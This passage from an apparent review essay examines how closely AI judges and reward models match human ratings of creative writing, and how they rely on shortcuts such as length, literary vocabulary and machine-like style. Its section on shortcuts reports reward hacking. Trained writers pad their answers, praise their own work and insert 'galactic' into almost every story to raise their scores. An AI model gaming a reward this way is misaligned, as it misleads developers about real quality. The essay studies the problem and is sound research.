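The AI judges preferred machine-written stories even more strongly than the non-experts did. The researchers then looked for features that predicted the ratings. The experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in content from others written from the same three words, while the AI judges gave such stories lower scores. Both the AI judges and the non-experts favoured stories that used a larger number of different words.

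What each group had read may explain part of this. The models' stories were much alike, and the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times. The experts read the whole set, so they may have grown tired of the repetition. A non-expert read about 14 stories on average, and an AI judge that scores one story at a time has nothing to compare it with. Hume would say the experts had the advantage of comparison. If that advantage explains the gap, the AI judges might have agreed more closely with the experts after seeing a few dozen of the stories together.

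The experts recognised a machine's work 94% of the time, and they may also have marked stories down for that reason. The study can't separate this from a dislike of repetition. Two psychology students are also a small panel, and their agreement with each other does not show that novelists or editors would agree with them.

### Two studies of Persian texts

The two Persian studies reached different conclusions from similar material. Each used 100 short texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5, on themes such as love and despair. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with the average of the two raters' scores covered almost the same range as the raters' agreement with each other. This does not quite show that Claude matched a human rater, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. GPT-4o did badly on the fluency of the human texts, with an agreement of −0.26. The researchers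 had also hoped the models could label figures of speech, but both confused similes with metaphors.

Modarres and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score six qualities from 1 to 3. The models' scores agreed weakly with those of the five students, and agreement was particularly weak on emotion and attractiveness. The students also agreed poorly with each other. The reliability of their average score can be used to estimate how closely a sixth student would have matched it.

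| Quality | Reliability of the students' mean | One more student (estimate) | Average AI judge | Noise-free judge (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Overall creativity | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

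The estimates are rough because they combine two kinds of correlation, but they suggest that the average AI judge predicted the students' opinion of originality better than another student would have. It did about as well as another student on the next three qualities, and worse on emotion and attractiveness. The instructions may explain the result for attractiveness. They defined originality partly by the absence of clichés, which a model can look for, and attractiveness by the harmony of sound, rhythm and imagery. Noise in the human ratings can't explain that result, because the students were just as unreliable about originality.

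The second study used a different test from the first. "Fluency" meant correct and natural Persian in 2025 and the number of ideas in a text in 2026. The 2025 raters also helped write their test, which had three specific questions about each quality, answered on a five-point scale. People who design a test together will probably agree about how to apply it, which may have made their ratings easier for a model to match.

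### Ranking the makers of the works

*Creativity Benchmark* has the most clearly professional panel, but its results are hard to interpret. Sixteen language models wrote short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands, and the professionals chose between them in anonymous pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three different prompts. The researchers turned each set of choices into a ranking of the 16 models and compared the rankings, so the correlations measure agreement about models, not individual ideas. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant, and only five of the 27 did.

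The researchers conclude that AI judges must not substitute for expert review. But the professionals' own rankings may have been too noisy for any judge to match. The top-ranked model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time, and the gaps on single tasks were mostly smaller. If the pairs were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons per task. With that many comparisons, 16 equally good models would show a gap of about the same size between first and last by chance alone. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence of how the judges would do on ideas that professionals can clearly tell apart.

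Jiang and Chen removed noisy ratings from their data. Their 18 raters made about 80,000 choices between pictures that ten programs had redrawn in a given style, such as Japanese ink painting. The researchers discarded about 35% of these choices, either because the raters were almost evenly split or because their preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A). This made the ranking of the programs steadier, but it also meant that the AI judges were not tested on many of the comparisons on which people disagreed. Even so, with a plain prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored no higher than 0.51.

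### Prompts, rubrics and training

A better prompt made a large difference in Jiang and Chen's study. The most successful prompt had the model compare the two images for style and content, criticise its own analysis by asking which features the style requires and whether either image was distorted, and then choose. This raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Telling the models only to think step by step gave mixed results and often lowered the correlations. The researchers blame the lower correlations on vague talk of feelings, which the detailed questions replaced with things a model could check in the image. They acknowledge that the method may not suit conceptual art, whose value depends more on interpretation.

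Rubrics, or written judging criteria, barely helped the judges on the longer creative texts that Chen and colleagues used. The eight judges averaged 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. GPT-5.2 gained almost five points, but most of the others stayed the same or did slightly worse. But on one set of research reports, rubrics raised the average from 55% to 71%. Criteria such as thorough coverage of a topic are easier to write down than what makes a story moving.

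On the Persian texts, Modarres and colleagues also tried showing the models examples that the students had scored, taking the majority verdict of three models, and having three models debate their scores. None of these methods brought a consistent gain. When the researchers paraphrased the question about fluency, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones. A judge whose scores change this much with the wording of a question can't reliably match any panel.

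The marketing results also varied with the prompt, in no consistent direction. Switching from a prompt based on agency briefs to one adapted from a general creative-writing test raised GPT-4o's correlation on brand insights from 0.17 to 0.52. The same switch lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation on campaign ideas from 0.48 to 0.24. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best one will probably overstate how well the judge does on new work.

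Fein and colleagues got their best results by training judges on human votes, and selecting the votes carefully mattered more than having many of them. Small reward models trained on much larger but less filtered sets of votes levelled off at 65% and 70%. A trained model's score fell to 72% when it had to write out its reasons before choosing. The training and test votes came from the same Reddit forum, so some of the trained judges' advantage over untrained ones may come from learning what Reddit users like.

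### Why AI judges cannot vouch for one another

AI judges can agree with one another and still disagree with experts. In the story ratings that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, the three AI judges had the highest reliability of any group, up to 0.94, but they preferred the stories that the experts rated lower. Checking one AI judge against another is therefore an unsafe substitute for a human panel, even though panels are expensive.

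Language models can share leanings because they learn from much of the same text and often from similar human preferences. In a milder example, *Creativity Benchmark*'s three judges broadly agreed on the general creativity tests, but GPT-4o's scores on those tests had little relation to the professionals' ranking for marketing. The judges' agreement was therefore no guide to professional opinion, though they may still have been right about the tests, since the tasks were different.

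In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how closely models agreed with each other on 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group, and the researchers measured agreement among the resulting rankings using Kendall's W. Across groups, the average correlation between two models, calculated from W, ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos.

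The higher figures for videos do not show that the models judge videos well. The 28 video judges came from only five model families, and the researchers counted different sizes and reasoning modes of the same model as separate judges, so some of the agreement is between closely related models. No people rated the songs or videos. The only outside check was YouTube view counts, which correlated positively but unevenly with the models' ranking of videos. View counts also depend on fame and promotion.

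Disagreement between AI judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges each correlate at 0.80 with the same standard, the formula that linked a judge, a panel and the ideal critics implies that they must correlate at 0.28 or more with each other. For 12 of the 14 K-pop groups, the average correlation between models on songs was below 0.28, so the six song judges can't all have correlated at 0.80 or more with any one standard for those groups. Researchers can use this comparison to reject judges before paying for a human panel, but they still need the panel to accept one.

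*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* relies on data scored without such a panel. Three models scored long stories on scaled versions of the 14 Torrance tests to provide training material for other judges. One gave the top score 93% of the time, so the researchers dropped it. The average of the other two had a reliability of only 0.21, but their reviews still went into a training set of 263,911 stories. Another model checked 700 of the combined comments and rated 89% of them coherent and 73% faithful to the story. This check can detect comments that invent events, but not scores that readers would all disagree with.

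### What changes the result most

The type of rater made the largest difference. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, experts preferred human stories by 1.25 points, while non-experts preferred machine stories by 1.20 points, so the same AI judges could look very poor or quite good depending on which group they were compared with. Professionals may also differ by country. In *Creativity Benchmark*, American professionals favoured OpenAI's o3, as several of the AI judges did, while British and Australian professionals tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, but these differences were small and could be due to chance.

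Length seems to matter less than the question asked and the range of quality among the works. When Chen and colleagues divided their pairs into four groups by length, four of the stronger judges did no worse on longer creative texts, and some did better. On the Persian texts, the models did far better on originality than on attractiveness, although the texts and raters were the same. The high correlations in the 90-poem study came from poems of widely varying quality, while the marketing professionals had to choose between ideas of nearly equal merit.

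When a sample mixes human and machine works, the correlation between an AI judge's scores and people's scores can take almost any value, because the judge's general preference for one kind may outweigh its ratings of individual works. The short-story study can illustrate this, assuming equal numbers of human and machine stories. If the AI judges' scores had been unrelated to the experts' and non-experts' scores within each group, the difference in average scores between the groups would still have produced a correlation of about −0.55 with the experts and 0.50 with the non-experts. Even if the AI judges had agreed perfectly with the experts within each group, the overall correlation would have been about −0.12.

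When human and machine texts are pooled, a judge can therefore seem to agree with a panel just by sharing its preference for people or machines, or seem to perform poorly despite judging each kind well. Both Persian studies avoided this by reporting the two kinds separately. In the later one, the models' average correlation with the students on overall creativity was 0.34 for human texts and 0.20 for machine texts. The machine-text figure is the relevant one for a judge used as a reward model, since it will score only machine writing.

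## Agreement reached through the wrong features

If a panel usually prefers human stories to machine-written ones, an AI judge can match its verdicts by favouring whatever looks human-written. Human authorship is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the panel's verdict without being what makes a work good. Length and literary-sounding vocabulary can also be shortcuts. The experts may be judging well and without prejudice, even if the model relies on shortcuts to reach the same verdicts.

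### Why the match may not last

Suppose researchers test two judges on 100 pairs of stories. In 60 of the pairs, a person wrote one story and a machine wrote the other, and the panel prefers the human story in 54 of them. Machines wrote both stories in the remaining 40 pairs. The first judge is a program that detects machine writing and always picks the more human-looking story. It matches the panel on 54 of the mixed pairs and, by luck, on about 20 of the others. The second judge has some taste and matches the panel on 74% of pairs of either kind, so both judges score about 74% overall.

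Developers then use the two judges as reward models, which score only machine writing. The second judge still matches the panel 74% of the time, but the first drops to 50%. According to premise 3 of the argument for trusting a validated judge, a judge that matches the panel on a sample will match it on later works, and for the same reasons. The first judge relied on detecting authorship rather than on the panel's reasons, so its agreement fell once authorship no longer separated the better story from the worse.

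In the 2025 study of experts and general readers, a judge that always chose the human passage would have matched the experts about 73% of the time when the other passage came from a prompted chatbot, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when it came from a fine-tuned model.

### An AI-text detector as a judge of writing

Chakrabarty and colleagues built the Writing Quality Benchmark to test the reward model they later retrained on prizewinners' paragraphs. The benchmark combines five datasets into 4,729 judgments about which of two texts is better written. In four of the datasets, every pair appears twice, once in each order, so the benchmark has 3,344 different pairs.

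Besides language models and reward models, the researchers tested Pangram, the detection program that readers used in the prize disputes of 2026. They counted the text that Pangram rated as more human-looking in each pair as its choice, and it scored 65.0% overall. No language model without special training scored higher, although OpenAI's o3 was close at 64.3%.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Source of the label | Detector | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained reward model |
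|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author and machine | Authorship | 100.0% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* and machine stories | Experts | 72.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and edited versions | Experts | 56.5% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Published author and student imitator | Authorship | 47.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
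| LM Arena | Two chatbots | Online voters | 48.4% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | | 65.0% | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

The detector's high average comes mainly from Synthetic Mirror. For this dataset, the researchers took 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by writers such as Alice Munro, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a version from a summary. They counted the original as the better text in every pair, without asking a panel. A perfect score therefore shows only that Pangram can distinguish human writing from machine writing. Without this dataset, Pangram's average falls to 56.2%, well below o3's 63.5%.

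The Art or Artifice pairs come from the Torrance study, where each group had one human story and three machine ones. Three of the six possible pairs in such a group are mixed, with one human story and one machine story, though the paper says a quarter of the pairs are mixed. A detector that got all the mixed pairs right and guessed on the rest would score 75%, and Pangram scored 72.6%. Pangram was close to chance on Style Mimic and LM Arena, where both texts in a pair have the same kind of author.

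The trained reward model had the highest average, 74.3%, but it too gained a lot from Synthetic Mirror. Without that dataset, its average is 67.9% and its lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The rest of its lead comes from LAMP, the collection it was trained on, though the test used different examples. On the other three datasets, o3 did at least as well.

The training may explain this pattern. In each example, a professional writer's edited version of a machine-written paragraph counted as better than the original. The writers mostly removed faults common in machine prose, such as clichés and needless explanation. A model could learn from these examples to prefer the less machine-like paragraph. That would be enough for a near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror but would not help it compare two human writers. One version of the reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, scored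 100% on Synthetic Mirror and 43.0% on Style Mimic.

The main version's 67.3% on Style Mimic is therefore better evidence of taste than its 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror. The detector was near chance on Style Mimic's human-written pairs, so the reward model must have used something else. But Style Mimic has only 150 different pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and its labels are based on the assumption that the famous author always wrote better than the student. In a trial, nine professional writers who compared only machine-written texts also tended to agree with the model's choices, which is some further evidence of taste.

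Other researchers have since used this reward model to measure quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used it to test whether writing that is harder for a language model to predict is better or only noisier. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to less predictable writing, with an average correlation of 0.109 for machine-written continuations. This can't easily settle the question, because predictable wording is typical of machine prose, and a reward model that penalises machine prose could produce such a small correlation without judging quality.

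### Pairs written only by machines

A benchmark can prevent judges from using human authorship as a shortcut by including only machine-written texts. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, first released in 2025. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, ranging from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements and product reviews. They also tried to match the texts in each pair for correctness and length, so that a judge would have to rely on creativity, style and emotional effect.

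Two creative writing teachers drafted the tasks, and 20 language models each wrote five answers to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions. Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, passed a test of their ability to criticise writing. In eight hours of training, they studied the scoring guide, practised on 50 examples with agreed scores, discussed disagreements and had their agreement measured. They then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3.

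The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three raters preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length. These filters exclude the cases on which qualified readers disagree most.

| Type of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy | Best result in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
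| Prompted language models | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% |

The standard reward models did barely better than chance, although similar models score about 95% on a well-known benchmark that mostly tests for errors and unsafe answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models have mainly learned to detect objective faults. If so, the models had matched people's preferences by detecting faults, which stopped working once both texts were free of obvious ones.

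They also credit written reasoning for the 81.8%, but only one model reached that figure. Another reasoning model of the same size and series scored 56.8% in English, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Fein and colleagues found that making a trained judge write out its reasons lowered its score on *LitBench*.

A judge could still use signs of machine authorship as a shortcut in these pairs, because some machine texts sound more like a chatbot than others. The scoring guide assigned 1 point to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading above every paragraph, or use words like "quantum" outside science. A judge could learn to penalise those habits without assessing how good the writing is.

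On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges agreed with the raters less than half the time, and their average was about 32%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 23 pairs, so a single low score could be due to chance. But so many judges scored below half that they may well all be rewarding something the raters marked down.

### Whether length remains a shortcut

The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench are less well matched for length than the description suggests:

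| Length in words | English, chosen | English, rejected | Chinese, chosen | Chinese, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,450 | 840 | 1,874 | 1,458 |
| Median | 962 | 792 | 1,341 | 1,219 |
| Standard deviation | 1,802 | 593 | 1,968 | 1,311 |

Whatever method the researchers used to pair the texts, the chosen text in an English pair is 610 words longer on average. The medians are much closer, so a minority of very long texts accounts for most of the difference. Ying and colleagues see the wider spread of lengths among chosen texts as a mark of creative work, which they argue can succeed at many lengths, while mediocre work follows a formula.

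That may be true, but a judge can also exploit the spread in length. Very few rejected English texts can be as long as 3,000 words, so a text of that length was probably chosen. For a rough estimate, suppose the two lengths in a pair are unrelated and each follows a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for lengths in which a few values are very large. A judge that always picked the longer English text would then be right about 58% of the time, more often than the average standard reward model or prompted judge.

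On this estimate, a judge would not reach 81.8% by using length alone, but it could still gain several points by using length only when one text was far longer. Researchers could check for this by rescoring the judges on pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. Balancing the whole set for length, as Fein and colleagues did for *LitBench*, is a stronger safeguard than discarding the most unequal pairs.

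A longer story can be better because it has more room to develop its characters, but length can also impress a judge when it adds little. Chen and colleagues give an example from research reports, in which a very long answer to a chemistry question devoted only a few sentences to the problem itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### AI judges that prefer machine writing

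GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, choosing the machine's paragraph over the published author's 92.5% of the time. A judge that guessed would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o could evidently tell the two kinds of writing apart but preferred the machine's. OpenAI's o1 chose the machine's paragraph 74% of the time, and the newer o3 did so 32% of the time. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-4o five examples with the correct answers, it chose the machine's paragraph about 60% of the time.

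A preference for its own writing can't fully explain GPT-4o's choices, because Claude wrote half of the machine paragraphs. Even if GPT-4o chose every one of its own paragraphs, it must also have chosen about 85% of Claude's. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), six models scored one another's poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. Three tended to rate their own poems higher than the other models did, and the rest tended to rate theirs lower.

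The preference for machine writing also depends on the question and on whether the texts are labelled. The models that Haverals and Martin tested showed almost no preference when they matched unlabelled texts to a style, but a strong preference against machine writing when a label identified it.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared an AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with human readers on 200 short stories. Half the stories came from a Reddit writing forum, and the other half came from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote 20 each. The readers and the judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, without knowing who had written them.

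| Dimension | People, human stories | People, machine stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every machine story full marks on six of the eleven dimensions, including creativity, so it could not tell good machine stories from bad ones there. It would be useless as a reward model for creativity, because a model in training would get the same score whatever it wrote. It also scored the machine stories significantly higher than the human ones on all eleven dimensions. The human judges found significant differences on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and they also scored the machine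 stories higher on those.

Tutone and colleagues recruited 115 volunteers rather than an expert panel. The volunteers included professors, students and people outside universities, and each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. Just over nine in ten were native Italian speakers, and volunteers could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some volunteers may have judged them in Gemini's wording, which could have hidden a preference for human writing.

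The researchers also examined which dimensions correlated with overall creativity. In the human ratings, creativity correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. In the AI judge's ratings, it correlated most strongly with elaboration, meaning richness of detail, and did not correlate with surprise. This suggests that the judge used detail as a proxy for creativity.

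The evidence for this is weaker than a sample of 200 stories would suggest, because the judge gave so many of them full marks for creativity. The human stories averaged 4.90, so they lost only ten points in total, and the correlation may depend on as few as ten stories. The study also tested only one judge, from an older generation than the models whose stories it scored.

Familiar wording may be another shortcut. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the words less well. Across all the stories, the judge tended to give higher scores to those with lower perplexity, even for originality and novelty. Much of this pattern probably comes from differences between human and machine stories, because among machine stories alone the link was very weak and in the opposite direction.

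Too much literary vocabulary can also mislead a judge. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) describes an experiment in which Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with a plain description of a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then added bodily images, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon until the text made almost no sense. The models rated phrases such as "Photons whispering prayers" highly, even with their reasoning features switched on.

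Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are very different. Critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" accused its human judges of a similar weakness. But Heilig's experiment is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the prize dispute, because he added the literary markers himself and removed the sense.

Asking a judge for its reasons may not reveal the shortcut. In *What is Good?* (2026), Birger Moëll studied how models explained their ratings of literary and informal texts, then weakened the vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure of literary passages to see what changed the scores. The stated reasons did not always match what affected the ratings. The scores responded mainly to structure and less to vocabulary, which seems to conflict with Heilig's result, though taking good words out of a literary passage is a different test from adding extravagant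 ones to a plain text.

### When a shortcut is a fair sign of quality

Defenders of these judges can reply that a shortcut often points to real quality. Clichés are both typical of machine writing and bad writing, so a judge that marks down machine-sounding prose will catch many real faults. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) offers some support, reporting that texts in which people marked more faults tended to get lower scores from the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. The correlation was 0.48 for news articles but only 0.19 for texts from MS MARCO, a collection based on web searches, and neither set was creative writing.

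The reply works best when the judge responds to the fault itself. If the judge lowers a story's score because of its clichés, a writer who removes them gets a better score and a better story. But if it lowers the score because of a harmless habit that often accompanies clichés, such as frequent dashes, the writer can raise the score by removing only the dashes.

A harmless habit in prose can still help identify a fault as long as the two keep occurring together. A magazine that receives hundreds of careless chatbot stories could use a detector of machine prose to decide which submissions to read last, though this would sometimes be unfair to a good writer with similar habits. The detector would not help the editors choose between two human stories, and it would become less useful as contributors learned to disguise machine prose without improving it.

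The reply is hardest to defend when a model is trained on a judge's scores, because the training rewards any change that raises the score. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes two such changes in creative writing, longer answers and added passages where the model justifies or praises its own work. A model trained with an ordinary reward model wrote answers 45% longer than one trained with the paper's own method, and included seven times as much self-justification.

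In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model using a reward model from *LitBench*. The reward kept rising, but the story-writing model's score on a separate creative-writing test peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning that mentioned the Reddit forum that the training prompts came from had grown from 1% to 59%.

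A taste for science fiction may well have helped predict votes on that forum. "Galactic" would have appeared in some of the good original stories and some of the bad ones, so relying on it could have done little harm. Once the writer put the word in nearly every story, it no longer helped identify the better ones.

The researchers got better results by having another model look for overused habits every five training steps and subtracting points for them. With these penalties, the writer's test score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. This method can catch a habit only after the writer has started to overuse it.

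Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair a reward model directly, in a separate experiment on replies to counselling patients. They added about 15,000 training pairs that penalized the habits they had found. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely moved, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new counselling model using the repaired reward model, its quality again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits.

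## Tests that separate judgment from imitation

An AI judge that matches its panel may be discerning quality, or it may have copied a prejudice that the panel shares, or it may be relying on a shortcut. One judge can do all of these at once. Suppose its score for a work is

S = aQ + bB + cF

where Q is the work's quality, B is a feature that the panel is prejudiced in favour of, and F is a feature that the panel doesn't care about but that tends to occur in the works it likes. An agreement figure can't show how large a, b and c are, because Q, B and F all help to predict the panel's verdicts. To find out, researchers have to change one of them while keeping the others fixed, or find works where they come apart.

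| Test | The judge discerns quality | It has copied the panel's prejudice | It uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Its score falls | Its score falls if the panel minds that kind of flaw | Its score falls only if the flaw disturbs the shortcut |
| Pairs with the same kind of author | It still matches the panel | It still matches the panel | It drops to chance if authorship was the shortcut |
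| Second panel | It matches both panels | It matches the second less well, unless that panel shares the prejudice | It matches the second only where the shortcut still works |
| Irrelevant change | Its score stays the same | Its score moves if the panel would have reacted to the change | Its score moves if the change affects the shortcut |
| Reasons | Its reasons are true of the work and account for its scores | Its reasons repeat the panel's | Its reasons sound plausible but don't account for its scores |
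| Later verdicts | It is right in some cases where critics later changed their minds | It repeats the panel's mistakes | It fails once the shortcut no longer accompanies good work |
| Optimisation | The panel and outside critics both like the high-scoring texts | The panel likes them but outside critics may not | Even the panel stops liking them |

### Planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, researchers damage a work in a known way and see whether its score falls. Like the key in Hume's hogshead, the damage is there whether or not anyone notices it. For example, if a story says on its first page that the gardener is blind, researchers might add a later scene in which the gardener recognises someone by sight.

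In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted plot holes of this kind in fairy tales, myths and other old stories. A language model picked a fact from the opening act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten version, so that the two parts contradicted each other. At least three people checked each result, and the 207 stories that passed went into a test with 207 unaltered ones.

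When asked whether each story had a plot hole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time. Nine undergraduates studying English, who checked 50 of the stories, did equally well. On a second set of stories, averaging 2,700 words, the best model reached only 61% and most were close to chance. All these models are from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

People's mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, while the models often reported plot holes that weren't there. Some models mistook a character's pretended kindness for an inconsistency, or treated magic in a fairy tale as an error. An AI judge that makes such mistakes might mark down a story for its irony.

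Sclar and colleagues told the models to look for a plot hole, which is easier than noticing one while judging a story as a whole. In a stricter test, a judge would score the original and altered versions without warning. The test would also need a third version with just as many harmless changes, because the altered stories contain machine-written sentences that could affect the score by themselves. No one seems to have published such a test with plot holes or swapped endings.

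Some judges fail even when the damage is much cruder. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) paired very short stories with copies that had their words in random order. They tested two families of small open models at several stages of training, from the raw model, which only continues text, to the finished assistant. Every model passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both raw models passed but all those trained further failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. That model may have treated unpredictability as creativity. Some others mostly chose whichever text was in a certain position. Larger judges may not have this problem, but researchers could easily check for it before using one.

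A test outside creative writing shows how often a small judge can miss a deliberate fault. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of chatbot replies, one meeting a stated criterion and the other breaking it. A second model judged each reply separately. It passed the good reply and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest.

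Moëll introduced subtler flaws into passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. DeepSeek R1 scored the passages on a ten-point scale in five separate runs. On average, scores fell by 0.4 points with plainer words, 0.6 with imagery removed, 2.3 with a generic voice and 2.8 with simpler sentence structure. They fell by 5.6 points with all the changes together, so the author's fame alone did not determine the scores.

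The differences between these losses are harder to interpret, because no human readers scored the damaged passages. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, the plainer version replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger", while the version without Morrison's voice is a flat report about a haunted house. Most readers would probably think the second change did more harm. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, which seems reasonable since Orwell's prose is much plainer.

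Researchers can also run the test in reverse by adding improvements. Chakrabarty and colleagues took machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, undid the edits, and restored them one at a time. Their reward model's median score rose by 0.2 with each restored edit, although it had trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none. The model is sensitive to small changes, but it is less clear that it is responding to quality. Each edit probably also made the paragraph sound less like a machine, so a detector of machine prose might produce the same rise.

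Planting a flaw in a story tests whether a judge notices defects, but a story without defects can be dull. A judge could pass every such test and still be unable to tell a competent story from a great one. Researchers also decide what counts as a flaw, so a judge that shares their prejudices will pass more easily.

### Pairs with the same kind of author

A judge can't succeed by recognising human work if people wrote both stories in a pair, or machines wrote both. An AI-text detector fell to near chance on such pairs, while the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained still did better than chance on pairs by human writers. Modarres and colleagues offer a similar check on Persian texts. Their seven judges agreed with human raters about as well on machine texts as on human ones for originality and elaboration, and better on machine texts for fluency. The judges can't have relied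 only on authorship to rate these qualities, though their agreement with the human raters was weak overall.

A judge's agreement with experts can drop on same-author pairs even if the judge wasn't using a shortcut, because two stories by the same kind of author are often closer in quality, and experts then agree less with one another too. Researchers need to compare the judge's drop with that of an additional expert who reads the same pairs. The test doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as length. It also can't detect a prejudice the judge shares with the panel, since the panel applies that prejudice to these pairs too.

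### A second panel

A second panel with different training can help show whether an AI judge has copied the first panel's prejudices. If the judge agrees with both literary novelists and crime novelists about the same stories, its agreement with the literary novelists is less likely to come from a taste peculiar to literary fiction.

Two studies, one by Chakrabarty and Dhillon and the other by Ismayilzada and colleagues, compared experts with general readers, which varied the raters' expertise but not their literary tradition. *Beyond Correctness* tested judges in English and Chinese and found no consistent pattern in how their accuracy changed between languages. But the texts and raters also changed with the language, so these results don't show what a second panel would have thought of the same works.

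Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, came closer to testing judges across traditions. They had models write 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, set in five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities rated from 0 to 100 how well the stories fitted their own culture, and five AI judges rated the same stories.

| Community | Agreement among the human raters | Correlation of AI judges with people |
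|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

Raters within the Luo, Kikuyu and AmaXhosa groups agreed with each other about equally well, so noise in the human ratings can't easily explain why the AI judges did so much worse for the AmaXhosa. The AI judges also scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the community's own raters did. Validating a judge on Luo stories alone would have revealed neither problem.

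Most outsiders would miss some of the faults. One story treated *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. Noticing this takes local knowledge, which Hume would have counted under practice and comparison. But Ochieng and colleagues measured cultural fit, not literary quality, and each community rated only stories about itself. No published study seems to have taken an AI judge that agreed with one expert panel and compared its judgments of the same stories with those of experts from another literary tradition.

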